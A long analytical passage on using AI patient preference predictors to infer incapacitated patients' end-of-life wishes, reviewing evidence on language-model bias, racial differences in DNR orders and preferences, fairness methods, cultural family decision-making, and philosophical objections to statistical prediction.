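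Even when a patient has stated a relevant value, a model may give it little weight. In *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, Basu (2026) gave four language models two patient cases, one from cancer care and one from cardiology. Each case came either with no statement of the patient's values or with one of 12 statements, such as caring more about quality of life than its length. The models recommended a treatment and rated how aggressive it was from 1 to 5. In all 96 trials with a statement, the models acknowledged the patient's values, but the statements changed the rating by an average of only 0.5 to 1.1 points, depending on the model, or 13% to 27% of the full range.

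A patient whose values conflict with the model's default depends on the model changing its recommendation to fit those values. With no statement of the patient's values, GPT-5.2's recommendations averaged 3.5 for aggressiveness, while those of Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Pro averaged 2.0. When Basu could specify in advance which way a value should shift the recommendation, the models shifted it that way between 62.5% and 100% of the time.

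The percentages probably understate how responsive the models were. A model that starts at 2 can become only one point more cautious, or 25% of the range, however strongly the patient feels. The experiment also used only two cases, the models rated their own recommendations, and nobody established how large the change should have been. Because the experiment tested treatment advice, it is only an analogy for predicting wishes. Still, it suggests that families shouldn't be reassured just because a P4's explanation mentions the patient's values.

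### People who leave too little data

S falls outside the best data on predicted wishes. The Swiss survey covers people aged 50 and over and their partners, so a model trained on it would have learned almost nothing about 26-year-olds. Other groups are included but very small, such as Italian speakers, who made up only 13 of the 667 people in the analysis by Meier and colleagues. If about half of those 13 wanted CPR, the estimated share for all Italian speakers would have a margin of error of roughly 27 percentage points either way. Ahmad wants developers to check overlapping groups as well, such as older Black women, and these groups are even smaller.

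The sample also included few people in poor health, with only 15% of the 667 rating their health as fair or poor. People often adapt to disability better than they expect, so a model trained mostly on data from healthy people would probably underestimate how many disabled patients want treatment.

A P4 would put people who write little, or who keep their messages private, at a disadvantage. Its predictions about them would depend more on the model's general training text, which Marchegiani notes is biased and culturally unrepresentative. Earp and colleagues point out that developers could also use sound and video, which would help people who talk more than they write. They also report a suggestion by Li and colleagues that a P4 for China would need medical knowledge adapted to Chinese conditions, not just translated questions.

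Collecting more data from everyone may not remove the inequality. The digital twins were more accurate for people with higher incomes and more education, even though all participants answered the same questions, so missing personal data can't explain the gap. It may exist because the model's training text contains less writing by poorer and less educated people, or because these participants answered less consistently, which would make them harder for anyone to predict. The twins were also more accurate for people with moderate political views and moderate religious attendance. If the same is true of treatment wishes, very devout patients would get worse predictions, although their faith may be the best clue to what they want.

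### What a chart teaches a model

Hospital records could fill some of these gaps, but Ahmad warns that they reflect the institution's perspective and often leave out what marginalized patients want. A model trained on these records learns to predict what staff ordered and wrote down, which may differ from what patients wanted.

Suppose 30% of a hospital's patients would want a DNR order, and the share is the same among those who need an interpreter and those who speak the local language. Staff discuss resuscitation with 80% of the patients who speak the local language and 40% of those who need an interpreter, and write an order for everyone who asks for one. The charts then contain DNR orders for 24% of the first group and 12% of the second. A model trained to predict the orders would predict that patients who need an interpreter are half as likely to want a DNR order, and relying on it would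 expose them to more unwanted CPR.

The mistake is to treat the absence of a DNR order as a wish for CPR. If developers used only data from patients whom staff had asked, they would find that 30% in each group wanted an order. This approach works only if those patients resemble the rest. If staff mostly raise the subject with the sickest patients, the model may overestimate how many of the others want a DNR order.

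Charts can also contain orders that the patient never asked for. Emily Moin, an intensive care physician in Pennsylvania, argues that doctors who decide on a DNR order on their own must make sure patients and surrogates know about the decision and can easily object, according to Belanger's Ars Technica article *Should an AI copy of you help decide if you live or die?* (2025). A model that learned from such orders would present a doctor's judgment as the patient's wish, and could recommend DNR orders for similar patients who want resuscitation.

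Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report in *Artificial Intolerance* that stigmatizing language in clinical notes skews language models' decisions. A note that calls a patient "noncompliant" could therefore change a prediction even if it contains no information about what the patient wants.

### Tests of bias in language models

A P4 would also inherit any biases in its underlying language model. In *Large language models perpetuate bias in palliative care*, Akhras, Antaki and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o in July 2024 with 100 provocative questions. Three palliative care physicians rated the answers and, on average, found bias in 33% of them. One question asked why all Black patients want to go to the hospital when they die. A model that accepts this premise would predict a patient's wishes from a stereotype.

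The researchers also wrote 84 pairs of questions that differed only in the patient's age, ethnicity or diagnosis. The physicians found bias in 26% of cases on average. When asked about opioids for a dying patient in pain, GPT-4o recommended them for both a white and a Hispanic patient, but brought up fears of addiction only for the Hispanic patient. The physicians often disagreed. At least one saw bias in 57% of the pairs, but a majority did in only 15%. The questions were designed to provoke bias, so the rates don't show how often it would appear in ordinary use.

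Newer models did better on a different task. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, gave 17 models descriptions of patients in pain and changed only the patient's race and sex, which were either stated or suggested by a name. None of the 1,386 comparisons in the main study showed a difference after correction for the number of tests. The result is firmer for pain ratings than for opioid decisions, where a smaller study by the same researchers could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points.

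The choice of model made a much larger difference. Depending on the model and its settings, between 6% and 93% of responses gave the same white male patient the high opioid dose. If predictions of treatment wishes vary roughly this much, a hospital's choice of software could affect patients more than their race or sex does.

Other tests have found that AI models' medical advice varies with a patient's background. UCSF CODEX's *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias* describes an experiment by Omar and colleagues with nine models and 1,000 emergency cases. According to Basu's summary of the experiment, the models gave systematically different recommendations when the researchers added certain labels for race, housing or sexual orientation. In *Dr. Bias*, Kondrup (2025) found that answers to medical questions differed with the sex, age and ethnicity of the person asking.

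Education can also matter. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* (2025) tested three Chinese models, including Qwen. In a case of anxiety or panic, Qwen's top three diagnoses included the one experts preferred 98.3% of the time when the patient had little education, but only 30.8% of the time when the patient was highly educated.

Some apparent bias may be noise. Young and Matthews cite a test in which six models changed their decisions 2.5% to 23.7% of the time when researchers repeated the same prompt. If switching the patient's sex in a prompt changes 10% of a model's decisions, the cause could be this inconsistency.

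None of these experiments predicted what patients would choose, so they are analogies too. They treat any difference in results between otherwise identical patients as bias, which makes sense for pain relief. For treatment wishes, researchers would need patients' own answers to check whether a model is wrong more often about one group than another. Developers would need the same kind of data for disability. *AccessEval* (2025) is a general benchmark of disability bias in language models.

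### Are relatives less accurate for some groups too?

If relatives also misjudge some groups more than others, an AI surrogate with a similar gap might still be an improvement. In the Swiss couples, each person predicted their partner's answers about treatment wishes. Accuracy differed little with the age, education or language of the person predicting. Women scored slightly lower than men on one of the three measures, by 0.24 points out of 11.

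The study could have missed large gaps in small groups. For example, Italian speakers got an estimated 0.25 fewer of the three treatment questions right than German speakers, with a margin of error of about 0.55. Earlier findings are also mixed. Meier and colleagues cite one study in which wives predicted better than husbands and another in which older people were more likely to know their partners' wishes.

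These comparisons show who predicts well, but judging fairness requires knowing whose wishes relatives get wrong. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* cites a study of African American dialysis patients in which surrogates and patients agreed on goals for end-of-life care only 35% of the time. That is far below the usual 68%, but the study measured agreement on general goals and had no comparison group, so it can't show that relatives of Black patients predict worse than other relatives do.

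The evidence that accuracy varies with the illness is stronger. In a 2018 study by Bravo that Clayton and colleagues review, surrogates' accuracy ranged from 43% to 83% depending on the scenario. An audit that compared only demographic groups could miss a difference that large, whether relatives or an algorithm made the predictions.

### Patients with nobody to speak for them

Unrepresented patients could gain the most from a prediction, but Moin objects that developers could never measure the model's accuracy or bias for them. In Belanger's article, Moin says developers train medical AI on "convenient ground truths", which come from patients unlike those who would need the predictions. Moin also thinks unrepresented patients would be the most vulnerable to the model's mistakes.

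A related problem is that Ahmad's planned tests at Harborview can check predictions only for patients who survive and can later say whether the model was right. Ahmad hopes for models that are right about two-thirds of the time, but a score based on survivors could be misleading. Suppose a model makes predictions for 100 patients and is right for 45 of the 60 who recover but only 20 of the 40 who don't. The test would show 75% accuracy, but the model's accuracy across all 100 patients would be 65%.

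Earp and colleagues reply that, without a predictor, decisions for unrepresented patients would take no account of their preferences. A P4 that was only as accurate as relatives could therefore be a major improvement for them. Even a less accurate one might help, because doctors often decide for these patients, and Meier and colleagues note that surrogates may predict patients' wishes better than physicians do.

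This reply is persuasive only if the predictor works about as well for unrepresented patients as for the people who tested it, which Moin doubts. One reason to expect that it wouldn't is that nobody can tell the developers how religious the patient is or give permission to use private messages, so the model might have only hospital records and public posts. Another is that no relative would be there to point out an obvious mistake.

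A bad prediction could also be worse than none, because a mistaken DNR recommendation would take away the protection of the usual default, which is to attempt CPR.

Researchers could test part of the objection by recruiting people who still have capacity but live alone and have no close relatives, and giving the predictor only what a hospital would know about them if they arrived unconscious. Comparing its predictions with the people's answers would show whether isolation and thin records make it less accurate, though not whether severe illness does. Until a predictor passes such a test, doctors shouldn't use it to justify a DNR order for an unrepresented patient. Moin's objection is weaker against showing doctors what similar people said in a survey, with the margin of error, if they would otherwise rely on their own guess.

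## Should a predictor follow group differences in wishes?

Differences between groups in hospital charts can reflect what patients want as well as bad record-keeping. In the United States, Black patients have fewer do-not-resuscitate (DNR) orders than white patients, and surveys suggest that this is partly because more of them want life-prolonging treatment. A predictor that ignored the difference would get some people's wishes wrong, but one that learned it from hospital records could also pick up the effects of unequal care.

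### What hospitals do and what people want

*Racial variation in the use of do-not-resuscitate orders* (Shepardson, 1999) examined 90,821 admissions to 30 hospitals in one metropolitan region. Doctors wrote DNR orders for 9% of African American patients and 18% of white patients. After adjustment for severity of illness and other factors, the odds of an order were 29% to 62% lower for African American patients, depending on the diagnosis.

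More recent data also show a gap. Raymond-King, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Race and Ethnicity and Early Do Not Attempt Resuscitation Orders*, studied 93,843 people whom US hospital staff resuscitated after a cardiac arrest between 2018 and 2023. Within 72 hours, staff entered DNR orders for 37.4% of white patients, 33.2% of Hispanic patients and 32.7% of Black patients. After adjustment, the odds of a DNR order were 27% lower for Black patients and 11% lower for Hispanic patients than for white patients. The gap looks smaller than in the 1990s, but the patients in the two studies differ too much to show whether it has narrowed.

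Not every study finds a difference. *Reversals and limitations on high-intensity, life-sustaining treatments* found no significant racial differences, after adjustment, in which patients later got a DNR order or switched to comfort care after beginning intensive treatment with no limits on resuscitation. Some studies have found higher rates of DNR orders among Hispanic patients than among white patients. For severe brain injuries like S's, most of the studies that tested for race found that doctors withdrew life-sustaining treatment more often from white patients, according to the review *Factors influencing withdrawal of life-sustaining treatments*.

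To find out what people want, researchers have to ask them or look at what they wrote. In *Racial and Ethnic Differences in Preferences for End-of-Life Treatment*, Barnato, Anthony and colleagues surveyed 2,847 older Americans in 2005 about what they would want if they had a serious illness and less than a year to live. In *Disparities in Advance Care Planning*, Gangavati, Johnson and colleagues (2026) asked 428 seriously ill Black and white adults what they would want if they were very sick with COVID-19 and unlikely to recover. In *Racial and Ethnic Differences in Hospice Use and Hospitalizations at End-of-Life*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2022) used interviews in which people who had known patients who died with dementia reported what the patients' written instructions, if any, had said.

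| | Black | Hispanic | White |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would want life-prolonging drugs that made them feel worse all the time (Barnato and colleagues) | 28% | 21% | 15% |
| Would want all treatment to stay alive as long as possible (Gangavati and colleagues) | 28.5% | not included | 10.3% |
| Written instructions asked for all possible care (Lin and colleagues) | 20.8% | 18.5% | 3.9% |

The group differences in wishes run in the same direction as those in DNR orders, so the orders probably reflect wishes to some extent. But most people in every group did not want everything done. In the COVID-19 survey, 56.2% of Black participants and 71% of white participants preferred to try life-prolonging treatment and switch to comfort care if it didn't help. By a rough calculation, race accounts for only about 5% of the variation in whether a participant wanted everything done. The figures on written instructions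 are the least reliable, because only about a fifth of the Black and Hispanic patients had left any, compared with 57% of the white patients.

The treatment patients receive is a poor guide to what they wanted, and it seems to be a poorer guide for Black patients. Dana-Farber's *Black cancer patients less likely than whites to receive the end-of-life care* describes a study that followed 234 white and 68 Black patients with advanced cancer until they died. White patients who had told a doctor they wanted aggressive care were three times as likely to get it as Black patients who had said the same. No white patient who reported a DNR order at the start received intensive care in the last week of life, but some Black patients with DNR orders did. A few of those orders were lost when a patient changed hospitals or a new relative took over. A model trained on the treatment these patients received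 would therefore learn less about what the Black patients wanted.

### Why the groups differ

Religious conviction is one likely cause of these differences. *Honoring Black Hopes* cites analyses in which religious beliefs, especially the belief that God could perform a miracle, accounted for racial differences. In the cancer study, Black patients were much more likely to believe that God would determine the outcome, but this did not explain the differences in their care. Both results can be right, because religious beliefs may explain differences in the care patients ask for without explaining differences in the care hospitals give them.

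People most readily attribute these differences to mistrust, with good reason. *Medical Mistrust Among Black Patients with Serious Illness* links mistrust to a history of cruel and involuntary treatment and to undertreated pain and poor communication today. A patient who suspects that a DNR order will make staff give up on her might well refuse one.

But the evidence that mistrust explains the gap is weak. In *Health Care System Distrust, Race, and Surrogate Decision-Making Regarding Code Status*, Black surrogates were more likely to want full resuscitation for the patient, but distrust of the health care system was not associated with that preference. Moorman (2019) found in *Racial-Ethnic Disparities in Attitudes Toward Passive and Active Euthanasia* that trust in providers did not explain group differences in opinions about withdrawing treatment and assisted death. In the survey by Barnato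 and colleagues, 61.5% of Black respondents worried about getting too much treatment and 25.6% about too little. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that they asked for more treatment because they feared neglect, although a questionnaire may miss the kind of mistrust that affects decisions at the bedside.

Some people want treatment because nobody has told them how rarely it works, but this can't be the main explanation for the group differences. In the same survey, about 8% of Black respondents and 9% of Hispanic respondents thought that more than half of patients who need a ventilator return to normal activities, compared with under 4% of white respondents. The gap in that belief between Black and white respondents was about 4 percentage points, while the gap in wanting a ventilator for an extra month of life was at least 15.

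The effect of cost on patients' wishes is harder to explain. In Stanford Medicine's *Ethnicity does not predict type of end of life care patients want* (2015), people who reported barriers to good end-of-life care mentioned finances and insurance most often, and ethnic groups ranked the barriers similarly. Barnato and colleagues found that respondents under financial strain were more likely to want life-prolonging drugs, though one might expect money worries to make people refuse treatment. The review *What are the palliative and end-of-life care needs and preferences* includes a study of US cancer patients in which 80% of Black patients and 54.1% of white patients were willing to spend everything they had to extend their lives.

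Hospitals also differ in how they treat dying patients. *Influence of Race on Inpatient Treatment Intensity at the End of Life* found that a hospital's share of Black patients strongly predicted how intensively it treated them. Among patients who survived, Black patients had fewer intensive procedures than white patients, so a preference for more treatment doesn't fully explain the pattern.

*End-of-Life Care for Older Adults With Dementia by Race and Ethnicity* (Oyeyemi, Ikesu and colleagues, 2025) used data on 259,945 patients who had died to test whether racial differences in care depended on which doctor patients had. In their last month, 14.3% of Black patients and 10.5% of white patients received CPR or mechanical ventilation. Among patients of the same primary care doctor, the gap was 2.9 percentage points instead of 3.8, or about a quarter smaller. The remaining gap could reflect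 patients' wishes or doctors talking differently to Black and white patients, and insurance claims don't show which.

### Does it matter where a wish comes from?

Suppose a Black man in intensive care who can still make his own decisions refuses a DNR order because he believes doctors gave up on his mother too early. Staff would respect his refusal without asking whether history had distorted it. If he then loses capacity, his refusal should count for just as much, because substituted judgment means choosing what he would choose, even if he would have chosen differently in a fairer country. On this view, a predictor may use any group difference in wishes as long as the wishes are sincere.

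Opponents worry about using a model to turn such wishes into predictions. The man might have changed his mind after talking to a doctor he trusted, but a prediction doesn't allow for that conversation. The model would also apply the pattern to other people, so a Black woman who never shared his fears could spend her last week on a ventilator because of how hospitals had treated somebody else's mother. Ahmad warns that consistency without fairness merely automates inequity.

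Much of this objection concerns inferring a person's wishes from their group, which respect for sincere wishes doesn't justify. The man's refusal is a reason to treat him as he asked, but not to assume that a stranger of the same race shares his view.

People still disagree about whether to follow wishes that the predictor gets right. It helps to ask whether the wish rests on a mistake. If someone wants a ventilator because she overestimates the odds of recovery, the predictor should aim for her informed answer, as with CPR. But a patient who insists on every treatment because he expects hospitals to undertreat him may be right, and the cancer study offers some support for his view. To correct for that injustice, developers would have to predict what he would want in a hospital that treated everyone equally, but doctors would then apply that prediction in a hospital that might undertreat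 him.

### Wishes that fit bad options

Injustice can also lead people to ask for too little. A woman might say she would refuse a long stay on a ventilator because her family would lose their home paying the bill. Philosophers use the term "adaptive preference" for a wish that someone has lowered to fit bad options. The usual example is Aesop's fox, who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour.

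Her wish is sincere, but it would probably change if somebody else paid. Earp and colleagues mention insurance status as a fact a PPP could use. If uninsured people refuse long treatments more often because of the cost, a PPP would predict refusal for an uninsured patient even in a hospital that had waived the bill. Developers could ask survey respondents what they would want with and without the cost, and hospitals could use the answer that fitted the patient's situation. If the family really would lose the house, the woman's wish to protect them should stand.

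Disability raises a similar problem. A man with paralysis may refuse treatment because he can't get help at home and dreads living in an institution. His refusal is an adaptive preference in the same sense. Yet many disabled people rate their quality of life higher than outsiders expect, a pattern researchers call the disability paradox.

It seems unfair to dismiss those high ratings as adaptive preferences too, as outsiders sometimes do, because disabled people know the life they are rating and outsiders are guessing. Discovering that walking matters less than you thought is different from learning to settle for less than you still want. A better test is whether the person would hold the same view if they had better options. If the man would no longer refuse once he had a home aide, doctors should be very wary of acting on his refusal. But doctors have no reason to correct the view of someone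 who remains content with their life even when good alternatives are available.

A predictor trained mostly on healthy people's answers could often be wrong about patients with disabilities. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 70% of healthy people say they would refuse a ventilator if they were paralyzed, but only 30% of people living with paralysis would refuse one. In a survey of 900 healthy people and 100 people with paralysis, 66% would refuse. A predictor that used this figure for everyone would predict refusal for every paralyzed patient and be wrong for 70% of them.

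Adding disability as an input would correct the average, though with only 100 respondents the 30% would have a margin of error of about 9 percentage points. The survey would also miss people who had refused treatment and died, so it might overstate how many paralyzed patients want a ventilator. Even so, the answers of other paralyzed people are a much better guide for someone who has lived with paralysis for years and then loses capacity during pneumonia. They help less with S, who was healthy until she collapsed and probably can't adapt to anything in a vegetative state.

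### Keeping some causes and removing others

Ahmad proposes path-specific fairness to keep real differences in values while removing the effects of bias. Developers would diagram the ways group membership could affect a prediction. One path might run from the group to religious conviction, and from there to a wish for CPR. Another might run from the group to rushed conversations, and from there to missing notes in the chart. Ahmad would let cultural values influence the prediction but block the influence of biased documentation.

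Suppose a predictor calculates the percentage chance that a patient wants a DNR order as

score = 50 − 20R + 3N

where R is the strength of the patient's religious conviction, from 0 to 1, and N is the number of notes in the chart about comfort care. If patients in group B average 0.4 more on R than patients in group A and have two fewer notes, the difference in average scores is

(−20 × 0.4) + (3 × −2) = −8 − 6 = −14

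A path-specific predictor would keep the 8 points that come from religion and remove the 6 that come from missing notes, perhaps by scoring patients in B as if their charts contained two more notes.

The method works only if the developers' diagram is correct, and they can't tell from the charts whether it is. Perhaps half of the missing notes are missing because religious patients chose not to discuss comfort care. Then 3 of the 6 points would reflect conviction, and removing them would make the predictions worse. Or bad experiences with hospitals may have led some people to rely more on their faith, and then part of the 8 points would be a result of injustice.

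The causes of group differences can be hard to separate. According to the review *Conflict in intensive care units*, experiences of racism during serious illness deepen mistrust and worsen communication. Poor communication could then strengthen patients' wish for treatment and also leave less information in their charts. The review also notes that adjusting for mistrust did not narrow gaps in how many people complete advance care planning, so measuring a suspected cause may not explain the difference.

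Even a correct diagram would not show which paths are fair. Mistrust is the hardest case because it is the patient's own view but may also result from injustice. A workable rule would be to keep anything that shaped the patient's wishes, including mistrust, and remove anything that affected only the record, such as missing notes. Developers could mostly follow this rule without a diagram by training the predictor on people's own informed answers instead of on medical charts.

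They would have to work harder to get those answers from some groups. Barnato and colleagues drew an extra sample of Black beneficiaries, and 48% responded, compared with 65% of the national sample. Black beneficiaries were harder to contact, but those who were contacted refused less often than others.

### Should race be an input?

Ahmad describes how a model trained on hospital data might learn that "being Black" predicts a lower chance of wanting a DNR order. The surveys suggest this is true on average, but that doesn't settle whether a predictor should use it. The COVID-19 survey helps show what is at stake.

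Suppose 1,000 Black and 1,000 white patients are on life support and not improving. As in the survey, 28.5% of the Black patients and 10.3% of the white patients want treatment to continue anyway, and we assume the rest want it to stop. If stopping treatment by mistake is three times as bad as continuing unwanted treatment, the predictor recommends stopping only when the chance that a patient would agree is above 75%. It estimates that chance at 80.6% for every patient if it doesn't use race, and at 89.7% for white patients and 71.5% for Black patients if it does.

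| | Race left out | Race included |
|---|---|---|
| White patients: mistaken advice to stop | 103 | 103 |
| Black patients: mistaken advice to stop | 285 | 0 |
| Black patients: unwanted treatment continues | 0 | 715 |
| Total harm to Black patients | 855 | 715 |

Including race reduces the total harm to Black patients and prevents all 285 of the worst errors in that group, but it does this by continuing treatment for 715 people who wanted it to stop, solely because they are Black. Barnato and colleagues considered whether Black respondents worried about too much treatment because they feared this kind of "statistical discrimination" by doctors. Their data didn't support that explanation, but patients would face a real risk of such discrimination if a hospital used this kind of predictor.

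The result depends on the cutoff. If wrongly stopping treatment were only twice as bad as wrongly continuing it, the cutoff would be 67%, and race would not change any recommendation.

Leaving race out doesn't make a predictor neutral. White people made up 85% of the older population in the 2005 survey after weighting, so a model that treated everyone alike would mostly predict what white people want. A model given a patient's language or address could also partly infer race from them.

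The best solution is to replace race with the facts it stands in for, such as religious belief, expectations about recovery and experience of poor care. A Black patient who isn't religious would no longer get a prediction based on other people's faith. These facts won't capture everything that race predicts. After Barnato and colleagues adjusted for education, financial strain, beliefs about ventilators and other factors, Black respondents still had about twice the odds of wanting a ventilator.

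Hospitals should record race to check whether predictions are as reliable for Black patients as for white patients, but should not use it to make individual predictions. If predictions are less reliable for Black patients, doctors should tell those patients' families that the prediction is unreliable and make no recommendation from it. Leaving race out makes predictions somewhat less accurate, but race is weak evidence about a decision this personal, and many patients would object to its use. Anti-discrimination law may also restrict its use.

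### When families decide together

Substituted judgment assumes that the decision belongs to the patient. Earp and colleagues describe it as the usual standard in cultures that highly value individual choice, and Ahmad argues that developers shouldn't assume it applies elsewhere.

In Ahmad's account of Confucian ethics, people act well by fulfilling their roles as children, parents or doctors, and families usually make end-of-life decisions together. An AI surrogate might help relatives negotiate while respecting hierarchy, instead of predicting one person's preference. In Islamic ethics, life is a trust from God, and the principle of *shura*, or consultation, brings the family, the doctors and the patient's own preference into the decision. For Hindu and Buddhist settings, Ahmad suggests a system that guides families towards decisions that minimize suffering and attachment while honoring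 duty. Data from Indigenous peoples should remain under their communities' control.

Ahmad's sketches are short and don't show how many people in each tradition want decisions made this way. Most older Korean and Japanese adults prefer that relatives decide, which supports the general point. But the review *Spirituality and Religiosity in End-of-Life Decision-Making in Intensive Care Units* found that although religion affected how families took part and how people felt about DNR orders, it did not uniformly determine what they decided.

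Ahmad's proposals also change the tool's purpose from predicting a patient's wishes to giving moral advice, since the tool would steer families towards less attachment. A patient might have rejected that advice even if they belonged to the tradition it came from.

Letting the family decide doesn't settle much either when the family is divided. If S had grown up in a community where families decide together, her husband and parents would still disagree, and someone would have to decide whose view prevails. A tool that gave weight to family hierarchy might favor her parents. That would be right if S would have deferred to them, but badly wrong if she had spent her adult life freeing herself from their authority. A P4 might help by predicting how much she would want her family to decide, but it would also have to predict which relatives she would want to involve.

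Some local adaptation is necessary, and Earp and colleagues report that Li and colleagues argue for it in the case of a P4 in China. A predictor needs information about which treatments a local hospital offers and what people there mean by the words they use. Assuming that a Chinese patient wants her eldest son to decide is much riskier, because it is a claim about her as an individual.

Suppose 70% of a community want their families to decide. A hospital that used a family-led setting for the whole community would be wrong about the other 30%. Those patients are probably the most likely to disagree with their relatives, and the relatives would have little reason to point out the mistake. Moorman found more varied opinions about ending life among people of color than among white Americans, so a cultural label may be least informative for the patients hospitals are most likely to label.

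Raymond-King and colleagues cite earlier research reporting that some American Indian tribes may avoid talking about death for fear of bringing it on, but they stress that these communities differ. A system that avoided the subject with every American Indian patient would respect some patients' wishes but deny others a conversation they wanted.

Ahmad wants communities to help design the systems, which should at least improve the questions. Members might point out, for example, that developers had forgotten to ask whether a patient would want a religious leader consulted. But the people who speak for a community may be older or more devout than the rest of it, and they can't answer for an individual. Doctors should ask patients, while they still have capacity, who should decide for them and whose views should count. If nobody asked, the community's 70% figure is a good reason to bring the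 family in early, but doctors should still look for signs that this patient was one of the 30%.

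## Does acting on an accurate prediction respect the patient?

Several critics argue that acting on a correct prediction could fail to respect the patient, even if developers solved these problems and doctors could trust the predictor for every group of patients. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* separates substituted judgment into a factual question, what the patient would have decided if she still had capacity, and a moral claim, that doctors and relatives ought to act on the answer. An accurate prediction answers only the factual question.

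### Judging a person by statistics

One objection comes from the law. In *Patient preference predictors and the problem of naked statistical evidence* (2018), Sharadin adapts a 1945 Massachusetts case. A blue bus hits Jane's car. The Blue Bus Company runs 99% of the city's blue buses, and the Red Bus Company runs the rest. A somewhat reliable witness says the bus belonged to the Red Bus Company. In a civil case, Jane has to show only that her claim is more likely true than not. If the witness names the right company 80% of the time, the testimony lowers the odds that the Blue Bus Company is responsible from 99 to 1 to about 25 to 1, still a 96% probability.

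Even so, the great majority of American courts would not find against the company. Legal scholars want evidence about this particular accident, such as a second witness who saw a Blue Bus Company bus. Raising the company's share to 99.9% wouldn't satisfy them.

In Sharadin's hospital version of the problem, you have written an advance directive that refuses extensive palliative care in exactly your present circumstances. But 99.94% of people with your characteristics want such care, so the ethics board concludes that you really do too, and the doctors provide it. Nobody proposes using a patient preference predictor (PPP) this way. Yet it is hard to say what your complaint would be, because people can be wrong about their own preferences, and if the percentage is high enough, overriding the directive makes you more likely to get what you want.

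Part of the complaint may be that the board misread the evidence. The 99.94% describes everyone with your characteristics, whether or not they refused in writing. Suppose one in 1,000 people who want palliative care would sign such a refusal by mistake, while 900 in 1,000 of those who don't want it would sign one. By Bayes' rule, the chance that you want the care is about 65%. If only one in 10,000 would make the mistake, the chance is about 16%. Sharadin could restore the puzzle by raising the percentage further, but real predictors fall far short of 99.94%.

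Sharadin considers two explanations for the unease. One is that the doctors treat your group membership as the cause of your preferences, when you formed them for your own reasons. The other is that the unease is a mistake. Suppose you learn that National Public Radio listeners tend to prefer wine to ale, so you take wine to a dinner host who listens to it. You haven't denied that she formed her own tastes. She may take offense if you explain the gift by mentioning the radio, but that should pass once you add that you only wanted to bring something she would like. Sharadin leans towards the second explanation and concludes that anyone who objects to naked statistics in court should also object to them in hospital.

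The wine example is persuasive, but the parallel with courts is doubtful. If courts followed the percentages, the Blue Bus Company would pay for every accident in which nobody identified the bus, and the Red Bus Company would never pay for any of them, however badly its drivers behaved. That is a good reason for courts to reject evidence that is purely statistical, but it doesn't apply when doctors estimate what a patient wants.

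Jardas, Wasserman and Wendler replied to Sharadin and other critics in 2022, arguing that a patient preference predictor (PPP) needs only correlations. If people born in the Midwest refuse aggressive treatment more often than people born in the Northeast, a patient's birthplace helps to predict her wish even if it never influenced her. They add that a PPP should use all the available predictors, including facts about the individual, and that relatives could still say that this patient was different. For an unrepresented patient, doctors would have little besides the prediction to go on. Mainz (2022), in *The Patient preference predictor and the objection from higher-order preferences*, found their defense of the PPP convincing but raised a new objection.

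Their best reply is that a court presumes the defendant is not liable, and anyone using statistics against the defendant has to overcome that presumption. Many treatment decisions have no such default, for example whether to put someone with moderate Alzheimer's disease and pneumonia on a ventilator. But CPR is given by default, so by the same reasoning group statistics alone shouldn't justify a DNR order. Nor should they justify withdrawing S's tube feeding where the law requires clear and convincing evidence of her wishes, as Missouri's did in Nancy Cruzan's case.

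Using all the available predictors also leaves developers with choices. Sharadin (2019), in *Should Aggregate Patient Preference Data Be Used to Make Decisions*, notes that they have to decide which facts to include and how to weigh them, and that several models may be equally reasonable. If one model estimates a 40% chance that S would want tube feeding and another estimates 60%, the recommendation depends on which model the hospital uses.

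### Would the patient's own data solve the problem?

Earp and colleagues proposed the personalized patient preference predictor (P4) partly to answer this objection. They argued in 2024 that a P4's predictions would reflect S's reasons and values more directly because it would learn from her own messages and earlier decisions.

Marchegiani tests this claim with two conditions, accuracy and justification. A prediction is justified if it rests on beliefs and values the patient expressed; facts about her are not enough. Without relevant messages from the patient, a personalized patient preference predictor (P4) might be accurate but would not be justified, because it would rely on group statistics, as a patient preference predictor (PPP) does.

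Both kinds of evidence are statistical. Even a message in which S says she never wants to live on machines is useful because people who write such things usually mean them. A better distinction is whether the evidence would have been different if her wish had been different. If S had wanted to be kept alive, she probably wouldn't have written the message, but she would still have been a 26-year-old woman. Likewise, if another company's bus had hit Jane, a witness might have seen something else, but the Blue Bus Company would still run 99% of the blue buses.

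The objection is partly right, because a predictor that used only S's age, sex and education would give the same answer whatever she wanted. If she were an exception, nothing she had said or done could have prevented the mistake. That is a good reason to look for S's own words, even if they barely improve average accuracy, but not a reason to ignore the statistics if nobody finds any.

Developers could check whether a P4 responds to the patient's own words by replacing her statements about treatment with opposite ones. If the prediction stays the same, the P4 is in effect a PPP.

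Relatives are open to the same criticism. A husband who reasons that no young woman would want to live like this is also generalizing from a group, probably less reliably than a survey would. A father who assumes his daughter wants what he wants would give the same answer whatever she wanted.

### Does anyone have to understand the patient's reasons?

In *Potentially Perilous Preference Parrots*, Starke and Jox (2024) argue that respecting someone's autonomy means understanding and applying the reasoning behind her preferences, which requires knowing her and her life story well. An accurate prediction is not enough, because it could be correct by chance. They also argue that only another autonomous agent can fully respect a person's autonomy, and that software is still far from being one.

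Earp and colleagues reply that families often don't need to know the patient's reasons. Suppose Grandpa wants no treatment if he is in a coma with less than a 25% chance of recovering his mental capacities. His family can respect that preference without knowing why he holds it, and he may not have reached it by reasoning. Earp and colleagues also doubt that relatives often understand a patient's reasons, given how inaccurate their predictions are.

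The reply works as long as Grandpa had the situation in mind. But if doctors put his chances at 30%, his family may need his reasons to work out what he would want. They might choose treatment if he feared pain that doctors can now control, but might not if he dreaded being dependent. This shows only that reasons are useful evidence, so a predictor that ignored them would be less accurate in such cases. The worry about chance is also weak when the predictor is reliable. Deciding S's fate by flipping a coin would be insulting even if the coin gave the right answer, but a method that is right nine times out of ten is very different from a coin flip.

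Another critic, S. D. John, holds that people deciding for a patient should use only reasons and evidence that she would have considered herself. For example, an observant Catholic might regard her religion, but not her age, as a reason to choose a treatment. On this view, doctors shouldn't use her age to predict her wish, even if it made the prediction more accurate.

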